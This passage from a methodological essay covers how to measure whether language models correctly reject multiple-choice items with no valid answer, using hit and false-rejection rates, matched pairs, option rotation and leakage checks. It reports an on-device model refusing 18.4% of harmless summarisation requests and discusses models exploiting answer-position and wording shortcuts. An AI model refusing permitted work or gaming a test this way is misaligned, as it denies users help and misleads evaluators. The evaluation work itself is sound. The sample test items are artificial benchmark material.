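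Existing experiments mostly try one of these changes at a time, on different models and questions, so nobody can compare the sizes of the effects. A better experiment would use new questions that the model has already answered correctly without options, and vary both the distractors and the warning, because irrelevant distractors also act as a warning. For example, offering three cities as the chemical symbol for potassium signals that the question is faulty. If close distractors still cause many more forced choices than irrelevant ones after a clear warning, the model is probably choosing the least wrong option. If the difference disappears, the models that seemed to be doing that were probably just treating the question as valid.

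## Telling good judgement from a general readiness to reject

A program that answers "none of the above" (NOTA) to every question without reading it would score 100% on a test made only of rejection items. It would beat every model tested with the correct option removed. A high score on such a test is therefore evidence of judgement only if the tester also knows how often the test-taker rejects questions that do have an answer.

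The remedy is to mix in questions that have a valid answer, but how well this works depends on their proportion. The table gives expected scores on four-option questions that all include "none of the above" (NOTA).

| Strategy | NOTA is the key on all | On half | On a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose NOTA | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Never choose NOTA, guess among the other three | 0% | 17% | 25% |
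| Never choose NOTA, but know the subject perfectly | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Perfect judgement | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When NOTA is the key on half the questions, an expert who never rejects anything ties with the program that knows nothing. To see what the proportion does in general, let π be the share of questions with NOTA as the key, and let g be the chance that a blind guesser picks it. The guesser's expected score is

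$$\pi g + (1-\pi)\frac{1-g}{3}$$

At π = 1/4 this equals 25% whatever g is, so an ignorant test-taker gains nothing by choosing NOTA more often. Doing so raises the expected score when π is above a quarter and lowers it when π is below. But at π = 1/4 an expert who never chooses NOTA still scores 75%, so the total score is a poor measure of rejection.

The share of questions with "none of the above" (NOTA) as the key can change which of two models scores higher. In the results of Tam and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B scored 40.5% with NOTA as the key and 66.1% with NOTA as a distractor, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 20.6% and 76.0%. Qwen would score higher, by 53% to 48%, on a test with NOTA as the key for half the questions, but Claude would score higher, by 62% to 60%, if NOTA were the key for a quarter of them.

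### Two rates instead of one score

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study how observers detect faint signals. It uses two rates to separate judgement from readiness to reject. The hit rate, H, is the share of items without a valid answer that the test-taker rejects. The false-rejection rate, F, is the share of items with a valid answer that the test-taker rejects.

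The theory supposes that every item gives the test-taker some amount of evidence that nothing on offer is right. That amount varies from item to item along a normal curve, with the same spread for both kinds of item but a higher average for those without a valid answer. The test-taker rejects an item when the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

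$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value of c is positive for reluctance to reject and negative for readiness to reject.

| Invented model | Hit rate | False-rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| B | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| A, after a prompt to reject more freely | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

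Models A and B would tie on a test made only of rejection items, although B can barely tell the two kinds of item apart. In the last row, Model A's judgement is unchanged, although the 15-point rise in its hit rate could be mistaken for progress. A real model, Llama 3.1 8B, came close to B when Wagner told it to point out false assumptions. Its rates of 74% and 57% give a d′ of 0.47 and a c of −0.41.

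A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before dividing. The program that always rejects then has equal hit and false-rejection rates on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item, so its d′ is zero, as it should be.

A low d′ can have more than one cause. Someone who knows no chemistry will have a d′ near zero on chemistry questions, however well they understand that a question can lack an answer. On a multiple-choice test, a test-taker who picks a wrong listed option on a valid item has made a mistake but not a false rejection. F can't be calculated from accuracy alone, so evaluators need to record which option each test-taker chose.

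### Reluctance and over-claiming in people

Psychologists have met the same problem in tests of people. Martin Papenberg studied a format in which test-takers see the options one at a time and accept or reject each as it appears. Accepting a wrong option or rejecting the right one loses the mark. Papenberg found that reluctance to accept options raised scores.

A short calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a test-taker accepts the key with probability h and rejects each distractor with probability q, and that the key is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth. The chance of success is

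$$\frac{h\,(1+q+q^2+q^3)}{4}$$

Three people with the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2, can differ in how readily they accept an answer. One who accepts freely (h = 0.93, q = 0.69) scores 58%, a neutral one (0.84 for both) scores 66%, and a reluctant one (h = 0.69, q = 0.93) scores 63%. Accepting too freely lowers the score more than accepting too reluctantly because a test-taker may meet several distractors before the key, and accepting any of them ends the question. In this model reluctance helps only up to a point, but the eight-point gap between the first two people is unrelated to what they know.

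Over-claiming questionnaires deliberately measure the tendency to say yes, which is usually treated as a nuisance. Paulhus, Harms, Bruce and Lysy (2003) asked people how familiar they were with a long list of names, events and terms, a fifth of which didn't exist. The list might include an invented term such as "ultra-lipid" alongside a real one such as "photon". Recognising real items but not invented ones shows knowledge, while claiming to know both shows a habit of saying yes. The tendency to over-claim correlated with other measures of self-enhancement, meaning a flattering view of oneself, but not with cognitive ability. The measure still worked when the researchers warned people about the invented items.

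The evidence for a comparable habit with NOTA is thinner, given the mixed results of *A novel examination of none-of-the-above as it influences examinee item responses*. Readiness to reject can plainly distort a score, whether or not it is a stable trait that a statistical model should estimate.

### Two versions of every question

A false-rejection rate is less informative if the valid questions differ from the rejection items in subject or style, as the answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware did, because a model can then separate the two groups without judging any answer. A matched pair avoids most of this problem by using two versions of one item, alike except that only one has a valid answer. The two NOTA versions of the potassium question are an example. The model should see the two versions of any pair in separate conversations, or the second will reveal what was missing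 from the first.

Evaluators can score pairs by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two versions, or by pair-level scoring, which gives credit only when the test-taker gets both versions right.

| Strategy | Balanced accuracy | Pair-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose NOTA | 50% | 0% |
| Never choose NOTA, but know the subject perfectly | 50% | 0% |
| Never choose NOTA, guess among the other three | 17% | 0% |
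| Choose NOTA half the time, otherwise guess | 33% | 8% |
| Guess evenly among all four | 25% | 6% |
| Perfect judgement | 100% | 100% |

With four options, balanced accuracy rewards an ignorant test-taker for choosing NOTA. The blind guesser's score rises from 17% to 50% as g goes from 0 to 1, because NOTA is the right answer to half the questions and each symbol to far fewer. Scoring only the decision whether to reject avoids this, since every blind strategy then averages 50%. A blind guesser's pair-level score is g(1 − g)/3, which never exceeds 8.3%.

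The accuracies on the two versions, a and b, don't determine the pair-level score. It can lie anywhere between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on both versions passes 80% of the pairs if its mistakes fall on the same questions in each version, but only 60% if it never gets both versions of a question wrong.

Strict pair scoring does not show why a model failed a pair, because ignorance, a forced choice and a false rejection all count as zero. If successes on the two versions are independent, model A passes 76% of pairs both before and after the prompt to reject more freely, although its errors change from mostly missed rejections to mostly false ones. H and F are still needed to identify what went wrong.

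*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much requiring consistency can lower a good score. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four, each with an original question and three variations in its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a group counted only if a model was right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variations, these five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the strict score was between 7.6 and 80.1 points below a lenient one that forgave failed attempts.

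Part of this fall is expected because a longer run of correct replies is less likely. A model with a 97% chance of success on each independent reply gets four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row right 61% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only original questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, which makes failures more common than on easy questions in general.

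The benchmark's groups of questions also differ from matched pairs because their variations needn't change whether a valid answer exists. Failures on false-premise questions helped inspire the benchmark, but the variations test whether a model can repeat a success. A model that rejects everything would pass four differently worded questions about a winged leopard. It would fail one question in a matched pair, because that question has a valid answer.

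### Did training improve judgement or move the criterion?

Tam and colleagues tried to remove the weakness by training Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They put each question in MMLU's training set into the same three versions as in their main experiment. The model wrote eight replies to each version, and they kept only the sets of eight that contained both right and wrong replies. They then trained one copy of the model to imitate the right replies, and used preference training to teach another to favour right replies over wrong ones. They trained a third copy, the baseline, on questions without NOTA.

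| Test | Baseline | Imitation | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ordinary | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| MMLU, NOTA as key | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, NOTA as distractor | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GPQA, ordinary | 31.3% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, NOTA as key | 18.2% | 24.2% | 38.9% |
| GPQA, NOTA as distractor | 39.0% | 34.9% | 30.0% |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that played no part in the training. On both benchmarks, preference training roughly doubled accuracy with NOTA as the key and cost about nine points with NOTA as a distractor. (The paper's text gives 52.3% for imitation with NOTA as the key, but that figure is the average over both NOTA versions.)

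Part of that loss is harmless. Tam and colleagues read the baseline's replies and found that it avoided choosing NOTA. On the distractor version, that leaves three options, so a guess succeeds a third of the time instead of a quarter. Training removed this advantage, which came from avoiding NOTA and not from knowing the answer. The baseline's avoidance also suggests that at least some of the gain came from making the model more willing to choose NOTA, not from better judgement.

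The simplest possibility is that the trained model swaps some of its answers for NOTA, whatever the question. On MMLU, it would have to swap 41% of the listed options it used to choose to raise its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when NOTA is the key. Swapping the same share of its right answers on the distractor version would cut accuracy there from 64.1% to 38%. Accuracy actually fell only to 54.7%, so the model did discriminate. On GPQA, the same calculation requires swapping 25% of its choices and predicts a fall from 39.0% to 29.1%, close to the actual figure of 30.0%. The improvement on GPQA therefore looks very much like an indiscriminate habit, although GPQA has only a few hundred questions and the match could be luck.

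The MMLU result doesn't establish better judgement either. A model that lowers its criterion will choose NOTA mainly when it is unsure, and will keep the right answers it is confident about. Distinguishing this from a rise in sensitivity requires the false-rejection rate, which is how often each copy chose NOTA when it was a distractor. That rate can't be worked out from the published accuracies, because they combine false rejections with other wrong choices. The next table assumes a rate of 10% for the baseline, which gives it a d′ of 0.71, and shows what three possible rates after preference training would imply.

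| False rejections after training | d′ after training | Share of the gain due to readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.48 | None |
| 19% | 1.06 | About half |
| 30% | 0.72 | All |

All three rows are compatible with the accuracy of 54.7%. The middle row assumes that every mark lost on the distractor version became a false rejection and that nothing else changed. This is perhaps the most natural assumption, but it is a guess, as is the 10%.

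Counting the NOTA choices on the distractor version before and after training would mostly settle the matter. An evaluator could also prompt the baseline to reject more freely until its false rejections matched those of the trained model. If the baseline's hit rate was still lower, training had improved the model's judgement. Another option is to ask each question 20 times, use the share of NOTA replies as a graded score, and compute AUROC, which doesn't depend on where the criterion lies. Publishing the results for each question would also help, because the accuracies alone only show that the MMLU pair-level score was between 0% and 28.5% before preference training and between 12.4% and 54.7% after it.

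### An audit with controls

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) reports how often a model rejects answerable questions, a figure missing from the training experiment. The audit tested the small on-device model, with about 3 billion parameters, that Apple lets app developers use. The test included 110 questions with a false premise and 150 answerable controls. The model declined or challenged 34 of the false-premise questions (30.9%) and one of the controls (0.7%).

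A general readiness to reject can't explain those 34 rejections. A model that rejected 31% of items whether or not they had a valid answer would have rejected about 46 of the controls. The two rates give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 1.5, or 1.8 and 1.4 with the usual correction for small counts.

The model tested by Pandey and colleagues may detect far more false premises than it rejects, because its threshold for rejecting a question is very high. This explanation fits the numbers at least as well as their conclusion that the model fails to recognise when it shouldn't answer. With its estimated d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, the model would reject 84% of the false premises and 16% of the controls. However, that estimate of d′ depends heavily on a single false rejection, and three would lower it to about 1.6. The controls were also not matched versions of the false-premise questions,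 and the marking program gave the same credit for declining to answer as for correcting the premise.

The comparison with other small models is harder to interpret. Apple's model gave a confident answer to 69.1% of the false-premise questions, against 26.4% for Google's Gemma, 12.7% for Meta's Llama and 7.3% for Mistral's Ministral. The comparison table doesn't include the other models' false-rejection rates on the 150 controls, so we can't tell whether Ministral is the best of the four at recognising false premises or just the most likely to reject any question.

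The rival models refused none of 310 harmless requests to summarise a text, which is some evidence that they are not generally cautious. But Apple's model refused 18.4% of those requests, although it had rejected only one control question, and Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference. A model's readiness to refuse on one task is evidently a poor guide to its readiness on another, so the controls need to be the same kind of task as the rejection items.

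Pandey and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the system asks the model each question five times and abstains if the answers disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, confident answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 ordinary factual questions, accuracy among the questions answered rose from 42.7% (44 of 103) to 82.8% (24 of 29), but the system answered only 28.2% of the questions. It therefore abstained on or wrongly answered at least 20 of the 44 questions (45%) that the model alone had answered correctly.

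Treating that 45% as a false-rejection rate and 97.4% as the hit rate gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of −0.9. The comparison with the model's earlier d′ of 2.0 and c of 1.5 is rough, because the factual questions were much harder than the original controls. The remedy appears to have changed the model from very reluctant to very ready to reject questions, while hardly changing its ability to tell the two kinds apart. An app developer might still want the remedy if a confident mistake does much more harm than a withheld answer.

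## Clues that give the answer away: position, wording and frequency

Matched pairs catch a model that rejects everything, but not one that relies on a clue. In the potassium question, the distractors P, Pt and Po all begin with P, so K stands out whenever it appears. Someone who knows no chemistry could choose the symbol with a different first letter if there is one, and "none of the above" (NOTA) if there isn't. That strategy succeeds on both NOTA versions, and on a test made up of similar questions it would have a hit rate of 100% with no false rejections.

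Replacing Pt with Kr, the symbol for krypton, defeats the strategy, because K is no longer the only option that starts with K. Some rule will always separate the two versions of a single question, so the clues that matter are the ones that work across a whole test.

### The last slot

NOTA usually comes last. Elhady and colleagues always put it at the end of the list, and Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D with it. A model that favours the last slot will then look willing to reject the other options, and one that avoids that slot will look reluctant, even if the words "none of the above" don't affect either model's choice.

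People also favour certain answer positions. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess Where*, found that test writers tend to put the right answer in the middle of the list and that guessers tend to look for it there. Some of students' reluctance to choose NOTA may therefore be due to its position at the end of the list.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* traces the study of position bias in language models to two papers from 2024. Zheng and colleagues found that 20 models systematically preferred certain option letters, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options changed models' answers. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. They moved the right answer to every MMLU question to slot A, then to B, C and D. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst slots, in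 percentage points.

| Model | Answers at once | Answers at once, five examples | Reasons first | Reasons first, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that large models are much less sensitive to position and that models which reason at length are barely affected. The general trend supports them, but GPT-5.2 fits it poorly. Its gap was largest when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, reaching 20.8 points in Chinese even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The worked examples can also cause the problem, since their correct answers may fall on some letters more often than on others.

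These gaps come from ordinary questions, and position may matter more when the right answer is missing. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found that a model's answer tends to change with the order of the options when its top two are close in probability. Removing an option that the model was sure of will often leave its top two remaining options close in probability.

*When No Answer Is Correct* tested this more directly in its video experiment. Qwen3-VL-8B detected the missing answer 18.2% of the time with NOTA in slot A, 27.6% in B, 29.6% in C and 24.0% in D. The average, 24.9%, is almost exactly what picking letters blindly would produce. For this model, putting NOTA last made little difference, but putting it first lowered the rate to nearly seven points below the average. Part of that drop may be due to wording, because "none of the above" in slot A has no options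 above it to refer to.

### Rotating the options

The standard remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders. The simplest way is to shift every option one place to the right each time, moving the last one to the front. The table shows the resulting orders for the improved potassium question, with "None" standing for "None of the other options is correct".

| Order | Simple rotation | Rotation with balanced neighbours |
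|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Kr, K, None | P, Kr, None, K |
| 2 | None, P, Kr, K | Kr, K, P, None |
| 3 | K, None, P, Kr | K, None, Kr, P |
| 4 | Kr, K, None, P | None, P, K, Kr |

In both columns, every option occupies every slot once, so a preference for slot D helps each option equally. The average over the four orders therefore shows how readily the model chooses NOTA regardless of its slot. In the simple rotation, however, K comes directly before NOTA in three of the four orders. If the model's chance of choosing NOTA depends on which option comes just before it, averaging won't cancel that effect. The orders in the last column avoid this problem because each option directly follows each of the others exactly once.

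Rotation also shows how a preference for certain letters arises. Ok and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. They define the positional skew as the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers, counting only the questions that flip. If every option has visited every slot equally often, the standard deviation of the letters' shares over all the questions is

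$$\text{SD of letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

A question whose answer never changes contributes one answer to each letter, so only the flipping questions can make the shares uneven. Suppose a model flips on 20% of questions and always answers A on those. Letter A then gets 40% of all answers and each other letter gets 20%. The flip rate is 0.2, the skew is 0.433, and their product is 0.087. A model that flips on 40% of questions and answers A 62.5% of the time on those produces the same letter shares if it spreads its remaining answers to them evenly over the other letters. The letter totals can't distinguish the two models, although the second flips on twice as many questions.

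Across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Of the two corrections they compared, dividing out a model's general preference for each letter mainly reduced the skew. The other, combining the model's probabilities for one order with those for the reverse order, removed about a third of the flips, but partly by settling on the same wrong option both times. This is a problem for rejection items, because an answer that varied with the order can become a consistent forced choice. An evaluator would do better to report the plain average over the orders and the flip rate. In an exam for people, four random groups of students can each take a different order.

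### What to call it

"None of the above" makes sense only at the bottom of the list. If it is in slot B and the right answer is in slot C, it is literally true, because the only option above it is wrong, so a careful reader could defend either answer. Tam and colleagues replaced existing options with the phrase, apparently wherever those options stood, so some of their questions probably had this flaw. "None of the options is correct" contradicts itself when it is the key, because it is then a correct option. "None of the other options is correct" works in every slot, and two of the experiments described earlier used the similar phrase "None of the other answers".

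The choice of phrase can change a score considerably. Tam and colleagues tested three models with each of four phrases as the right answer.

| Phrase | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| No valid options | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| None of the options given is correct | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
| None of the above | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |

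Llama's accuracy varied by 19 points. Tam and colleagues say that the ranking of the models hardly changes, but Llama is at least nine points behind Gemini on three of the phrases and slightly ahead on the fourth. (The Gemini figures may belong to another model. The 31.7% is far below the 50.2% that Tam and colleagues report for Gemini 1.5 Flash in their main results, and close to the 32.8% of its smaller version.)

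All three models did worst when the option was worded "Answer not found", perhaps because the phrase sounds like the result of a failed search rather than a judgement about the options. The experiment can't confirm this, because it measured only how often models chose the phrase when it was correct. A phrase could raise that rate by making the option clearer, or by making models more likely to reject the other options even when one of them is correct.

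"I don't know" cannot replace "none of the above" (NOTA), because it describes the test-taker rather than the options. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) compared the two on questions with several right answers, where the model kept selecting options until it chose the one that meant stop. When that option was "I don't know" instead of NOTA, three small models selected more options, both right and wrong, and got the complete set right one to two percentage points less often. An evaluator should pick one phrase that rules out the other options, use it on every item, and try a second phrase on a sample of items to see how much the results change.

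### How often NOTA appears and how often it is right

NOTA is rare in existing benchmarks and unevenly spread. Tam and colleagues found it in 2.5% of MMLU's questions overall, but in 33% of those on conceptual physics, 22% of those on moral disputes and 19% of those on electrical engineering. An evaluator who wants to study rejection therefore has to add NOTA, and it's easy to add it only to questions where it is the correct answer.

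Suppose a test has 100 ordinary questions without NOTA and 100 in which NOTA has replaced the key. A test-taker who chooses NOTA whenever it appears gets full marks on the second hundred and never rejects a valid item. If NOTA is the key on *a* questions and a distractor on *b*, the chance that it is right when it appears is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here *b* is zero, so NOTA is always right when it appears. Offering NOTA on every question removes this clue, because its presence no longer distinguishes the questions with no valid answer from the rest.

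How often NOTA is correct overall still matters, because a blind guesser can gain by favouring or avoiding it unless it is right as often as any other option. WiCkeD produces this balance on the questions it alters because it deletes an option at random.

Kadavath and colleagues always replaced the last option with "none of the above" (NOTA). This makes NOTA correct often enough only if the right answer was in the last slot often enough, which can't be assumed for questions written by a language model. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models tested put the right answer in slot D too rarely. Replacing the last option in such questions would seldom make NOTA correct, so test-takers could gain by avoiding it.

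In a matched-pair test, NOTA is the right answer half the time, so a test-taker who knows the proportion has a reason to choose it. Students may notice the proportion as they work through the test, but a model that sees each question in a separate conversation can't, unless the worked examples in its prompt reveal it.

Wang and colleagues used examples in which NOTA was the right answer. On the MMLU questions that each model had reliably answered before, the examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with NOTA as the key from 24% to 49% but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 17% to 7%.

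A safer set of examples has the same mix of right answers as the test. Drawing a few at random doesn't guarantee this. In the WiCkeD version of MMLU, NOTA is right on roughly a fifth of the questions, so five random examples will include no such question about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power).

### Counting the options

Kim and Jung deleted the correct option from ten-option questions without replacing it, so a program could always tell the two versions apart by counting the options. The models evidently made poor use of this clue, since they still picked a listed option fairly often, but a model trained on such questions might well learn it.

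Deleting an option also changes the score from blind guessing. If a four-option question offers NOTA as a fifth choice, a blind guesser chooses NOTA 20% of the time when all four options are present and 25% of the time after one is deleted. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.17, even though the guesser uses no judgement. With ten options, the rates are 9.1% and 10%, and the false d′ falls to about 0.05.

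Replacing the key with another wrong option avoids both problems. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) did this for 194 questions about Arctic science. Both versions of each question had the same three distractors and an option to abstain. The remaining option was the right answer in one version and a fourth checked distractor in the other.

The extra distractor has to be about as tempting as the others. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a meaningless string, which kept four options but left only three that anyone would consider. The string was a surprisingly weak clue. When the models were told they could reply "no answer", GPT-4o did so on 59.5% of these questions and GPT-4o mini on 32.8%.

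### Answering without the question

Models can often find the right option without reading the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did better than always choosing the most common letter would, in one case by 33 percentage points. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reports the same for five reading comprehension benchmarks, with both the passage and the question hidden. Newer models do better still when only the passage is hidden. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, six of them scored 48% to 67% on the reading test RACE without the passage, and 90% to 96% with it.

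A high score without the question doesn't always come from the content of the options. Shown only the options from exam questions for Ukrainian judges, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, which is above chance. But it answered A to 92% of the items, and A was the key in 29% of them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* separates the two effects by forcing the key into each slot in turn. If a model picks slot *j* with probability *q_j* whatever the options contain, its accuracy with the key in that slot is also *q_j*. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the average accuracy must be

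$$\frac{q_A+q_B+q_C+q_D}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

When accuracy is averaged over all four key positions, a model that uses only position scores 25%, and anything above that comes from the content of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred the last slot, choosing it 45% of the time and the first slot 7.7%. Its accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the key in slot A to 65.0% with the key in slot D, but it averaged 35.7%, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no slot preference and averaged about 50%. Rotating the key through the slots would remove the effect of Sonnet's preference from the results, but not the effect of either model's use of content.

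The same leak can help a model reject every option. If distractors tend to sound slightly wrong even without the question, no option in a list of only distractors will sound right, and the model can choose NOTA for that reason.

An options-only run for rejection items should therefore use both versions of each pair, include NOTA, and hide the question. The evaluator can then calculate hit and false-rejection rates from the model's choices, as in the ordinary test. If the items don't give the answer away, the two rates will be about equal. If the model rejects 60% of the lists without a valid answer and 30% of the others, the d′ is 0.78. That much of any d′ in the full test may come from the options alone.

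Even if an item leaks its answer, a model may not use the leak when it can see the question. Balepur and Rudinger built 820 questions to test this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, and the 12 models they tested did not seem to rely on such shortcuts when they could read the question. For rejection items, an evaluator could split the pairs into those a model can solve with the question hidden and those it can't, then compare its results on the two groups with the question visible. Similar results would suggest that the leak has little effect on the model's answers.

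### Traces of editing

Evaluators usually make rejection items by changing sound questions, and the change can show which items were altered. Suppose the options for a sum are 12, 14, 16 and 18, and an evaluator replaces the key, 14, with 23. The list now runs 12, 23, 16, 18. If the valid questions all have their options in ascending order, a model can reject any question whose options are out of order.

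Edits to the question are just as revealing. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid workers to write more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. The questions had to look answerable, and workers often added a negation, swapped a word for its opposite or changed a name. If "never" is more common in the unanswerable questions as a result, a model can do better than chance without reading the passage.

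Wording also gave away answers in a related task, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found that people asked to write contradictions often used words such as "nobody" and "never". A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the correct label for about two-thirds of the pairs in one large dataset.

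Reasoning models do notice such oddities. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* quotes the reasoning of a model that was given four options but no question. Two of the options were identical ("an electron"). The model wrote that identical options would normally be a formatting error, then considered what the duplication might mean.

One control is to edit both versions of an item. If the evaluator replaces the key in one version, they can replace a distractor in the other by the same method, then sort or shuffle the options in both. Signs of editing then appear equally often in items with and without a valid answer.

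A simple classifier can check whether this has worked. The evaluator trains it to predict which items have no valid answer from surface features alone, such as the length of the question, the number of options, the presence of negations and whether the numbers are in order. Both versions of a pair should go into the same half of the data, so that the classifier isn't tested on a variant of a question it was trained on. An AUROC near 0.5 means that it predicted no better than chance. The word-only classifier reached 0.87 on Wagner's questions, which shows that an existing dataset can fail this check badly.

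Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can find clues that simple rules miss. On the Ukrainian questions, no simple rule about length or position scored above 30.1%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% from the options alone. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) tried five fixed rules on benchmarks about videos, using only the text of the question and options. On every benchmark, a model given the same text scored higher than the best of the five rules. An evaluator therefore needs both the classifier and the run with the question hidden.

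### When the model remembers the original

A model that has seen a question in training may remember its answer, which can help or hinder it in recognising that no option is correct. If it recalls that the answer to the potassium question was K, it can see that K is missing without considering whether P, Kr or Po might be right. It may also notice that one of the distractors is new. On a question this simple, recalling the answer is hard to distinguish from knowing chemistry, but on an obscure point of law, it could be mistaken for expertise the model doesn't have.

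Balepur and colleagues tested for memorised answers by showing models the question with four identical or blank options, or with no options, and asking for the letter of the correct answer. Only a model that had memorised the item could do well, and models beat the baseline in only one case, and only slightly. This check would not detect a model that had memorised the text of the answer but not its letter.

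*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* used a probe that is better suited to edited lists. It hid one distractor and asked the model to reproduce it, because nobody can work out an examiner's invented wrong answer from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. These models had probably seen some of the questions, which had been public since July 2024. But they were no better at answering the items whose distractors they nearly reproduced when the question was hidden, so memory doesn't seem to explain their success at answering without the question.

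Freshly written items are the most reliable protection, if the author keeps them private or writes them after the tested model's training has ended. The author can also write both versions together, so that neither is an edited copy of the other. Using a language model as the author is risky if models from the same family will take the test. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors for 113 of the Ukrainian questions, its accuracy with the question hidden was 38.1%, against 27.4% on the human-written originals. The sample is too small to establish that the difference is real, but using a model from another family takes no extra work.

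### Whether clean items are still natural

A critic could object that a test without regularities no longer resembles anything a model will meet, since exam writers do put NOTA last and real questions with no valid answer often look strange. Removing one pattern may also create another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports an attempt to stop distractors from sounding wrong by replacing them with the right answers to other questions. Sonnet's accuracy with the question hidden fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance.

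A test-taker who avoided Sonnet's choice in the new set and guessed among the other three options would be right 27.7% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it says this strategy makes the new set just as exploitable as the old one. The replacement reduced the leak considerably, although it made the right answer look less plausible than the wrong ones.

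Changing the format can remove the leak completely. LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, lists several statements in the question and offers options such as "i and iii", which contain no legal content. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% with the question hidden and 80.8% when it could see the question. "None of the statements" fits naturally into such a list of options. But the test-taker has to judge every statement separately in this format, which may be easier than noticing unprompted that a list of ordinary answers is missing the right one.

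The objection is strongest for clues that draw on knowledge of the subject. *BenchMarker* gives the example of a list containing a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and answer that question. The second route uses real knowledge. Likewise, a doctor who becomes suspicious before reading about the patient, because every listed dose is absurdly high, has noticed something that would matter on a ward.

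Clues that come only from how someone built the test have no such defence. Nothing about potassium makes NOTA more likely to be right when there are nine options instead of ten, or when the numbers are out of order. Evaluators can remove these clues by balancing them across the test, without making any single question look odd. NOTA can still come last in some questions, and some valid questions can have nine options. It is more sensible to leave in the clues that belong to the subject and publish two scores side by side, the ordinary one and the one with the question hidden.

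## Instructions and scoring rules

Instructions can affect the result even when the options contain no clues. If the prompt never mentions rejecting all the options, a model that picks a wrong one may only be following the instruction to choose. Mentioning rejection may lead the model to reject, so its response doesn't show whether it would have noticed the problem unprompted. Noticing a fault unprompted and judging correctly when asked are different abilities, so a single prompt can't measure both.

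### Telling a model to choose

In August 2024, Góral and colleagues gave models sums with only two answer options, both wrong, under three conditions. One added the hint "The answer may not be in the options", one added nothing, and one added "You must choose exactly one option". All three prompts also included "Respond solely with A or B", so even the prompt with no added line instructed the model to choose. The first three columns of figures show how often each model objected or gave the true sum. The last column shows each model's accuracy when one option was right.

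| Model | Hint | Nothing added | "Must choose" | Right option present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
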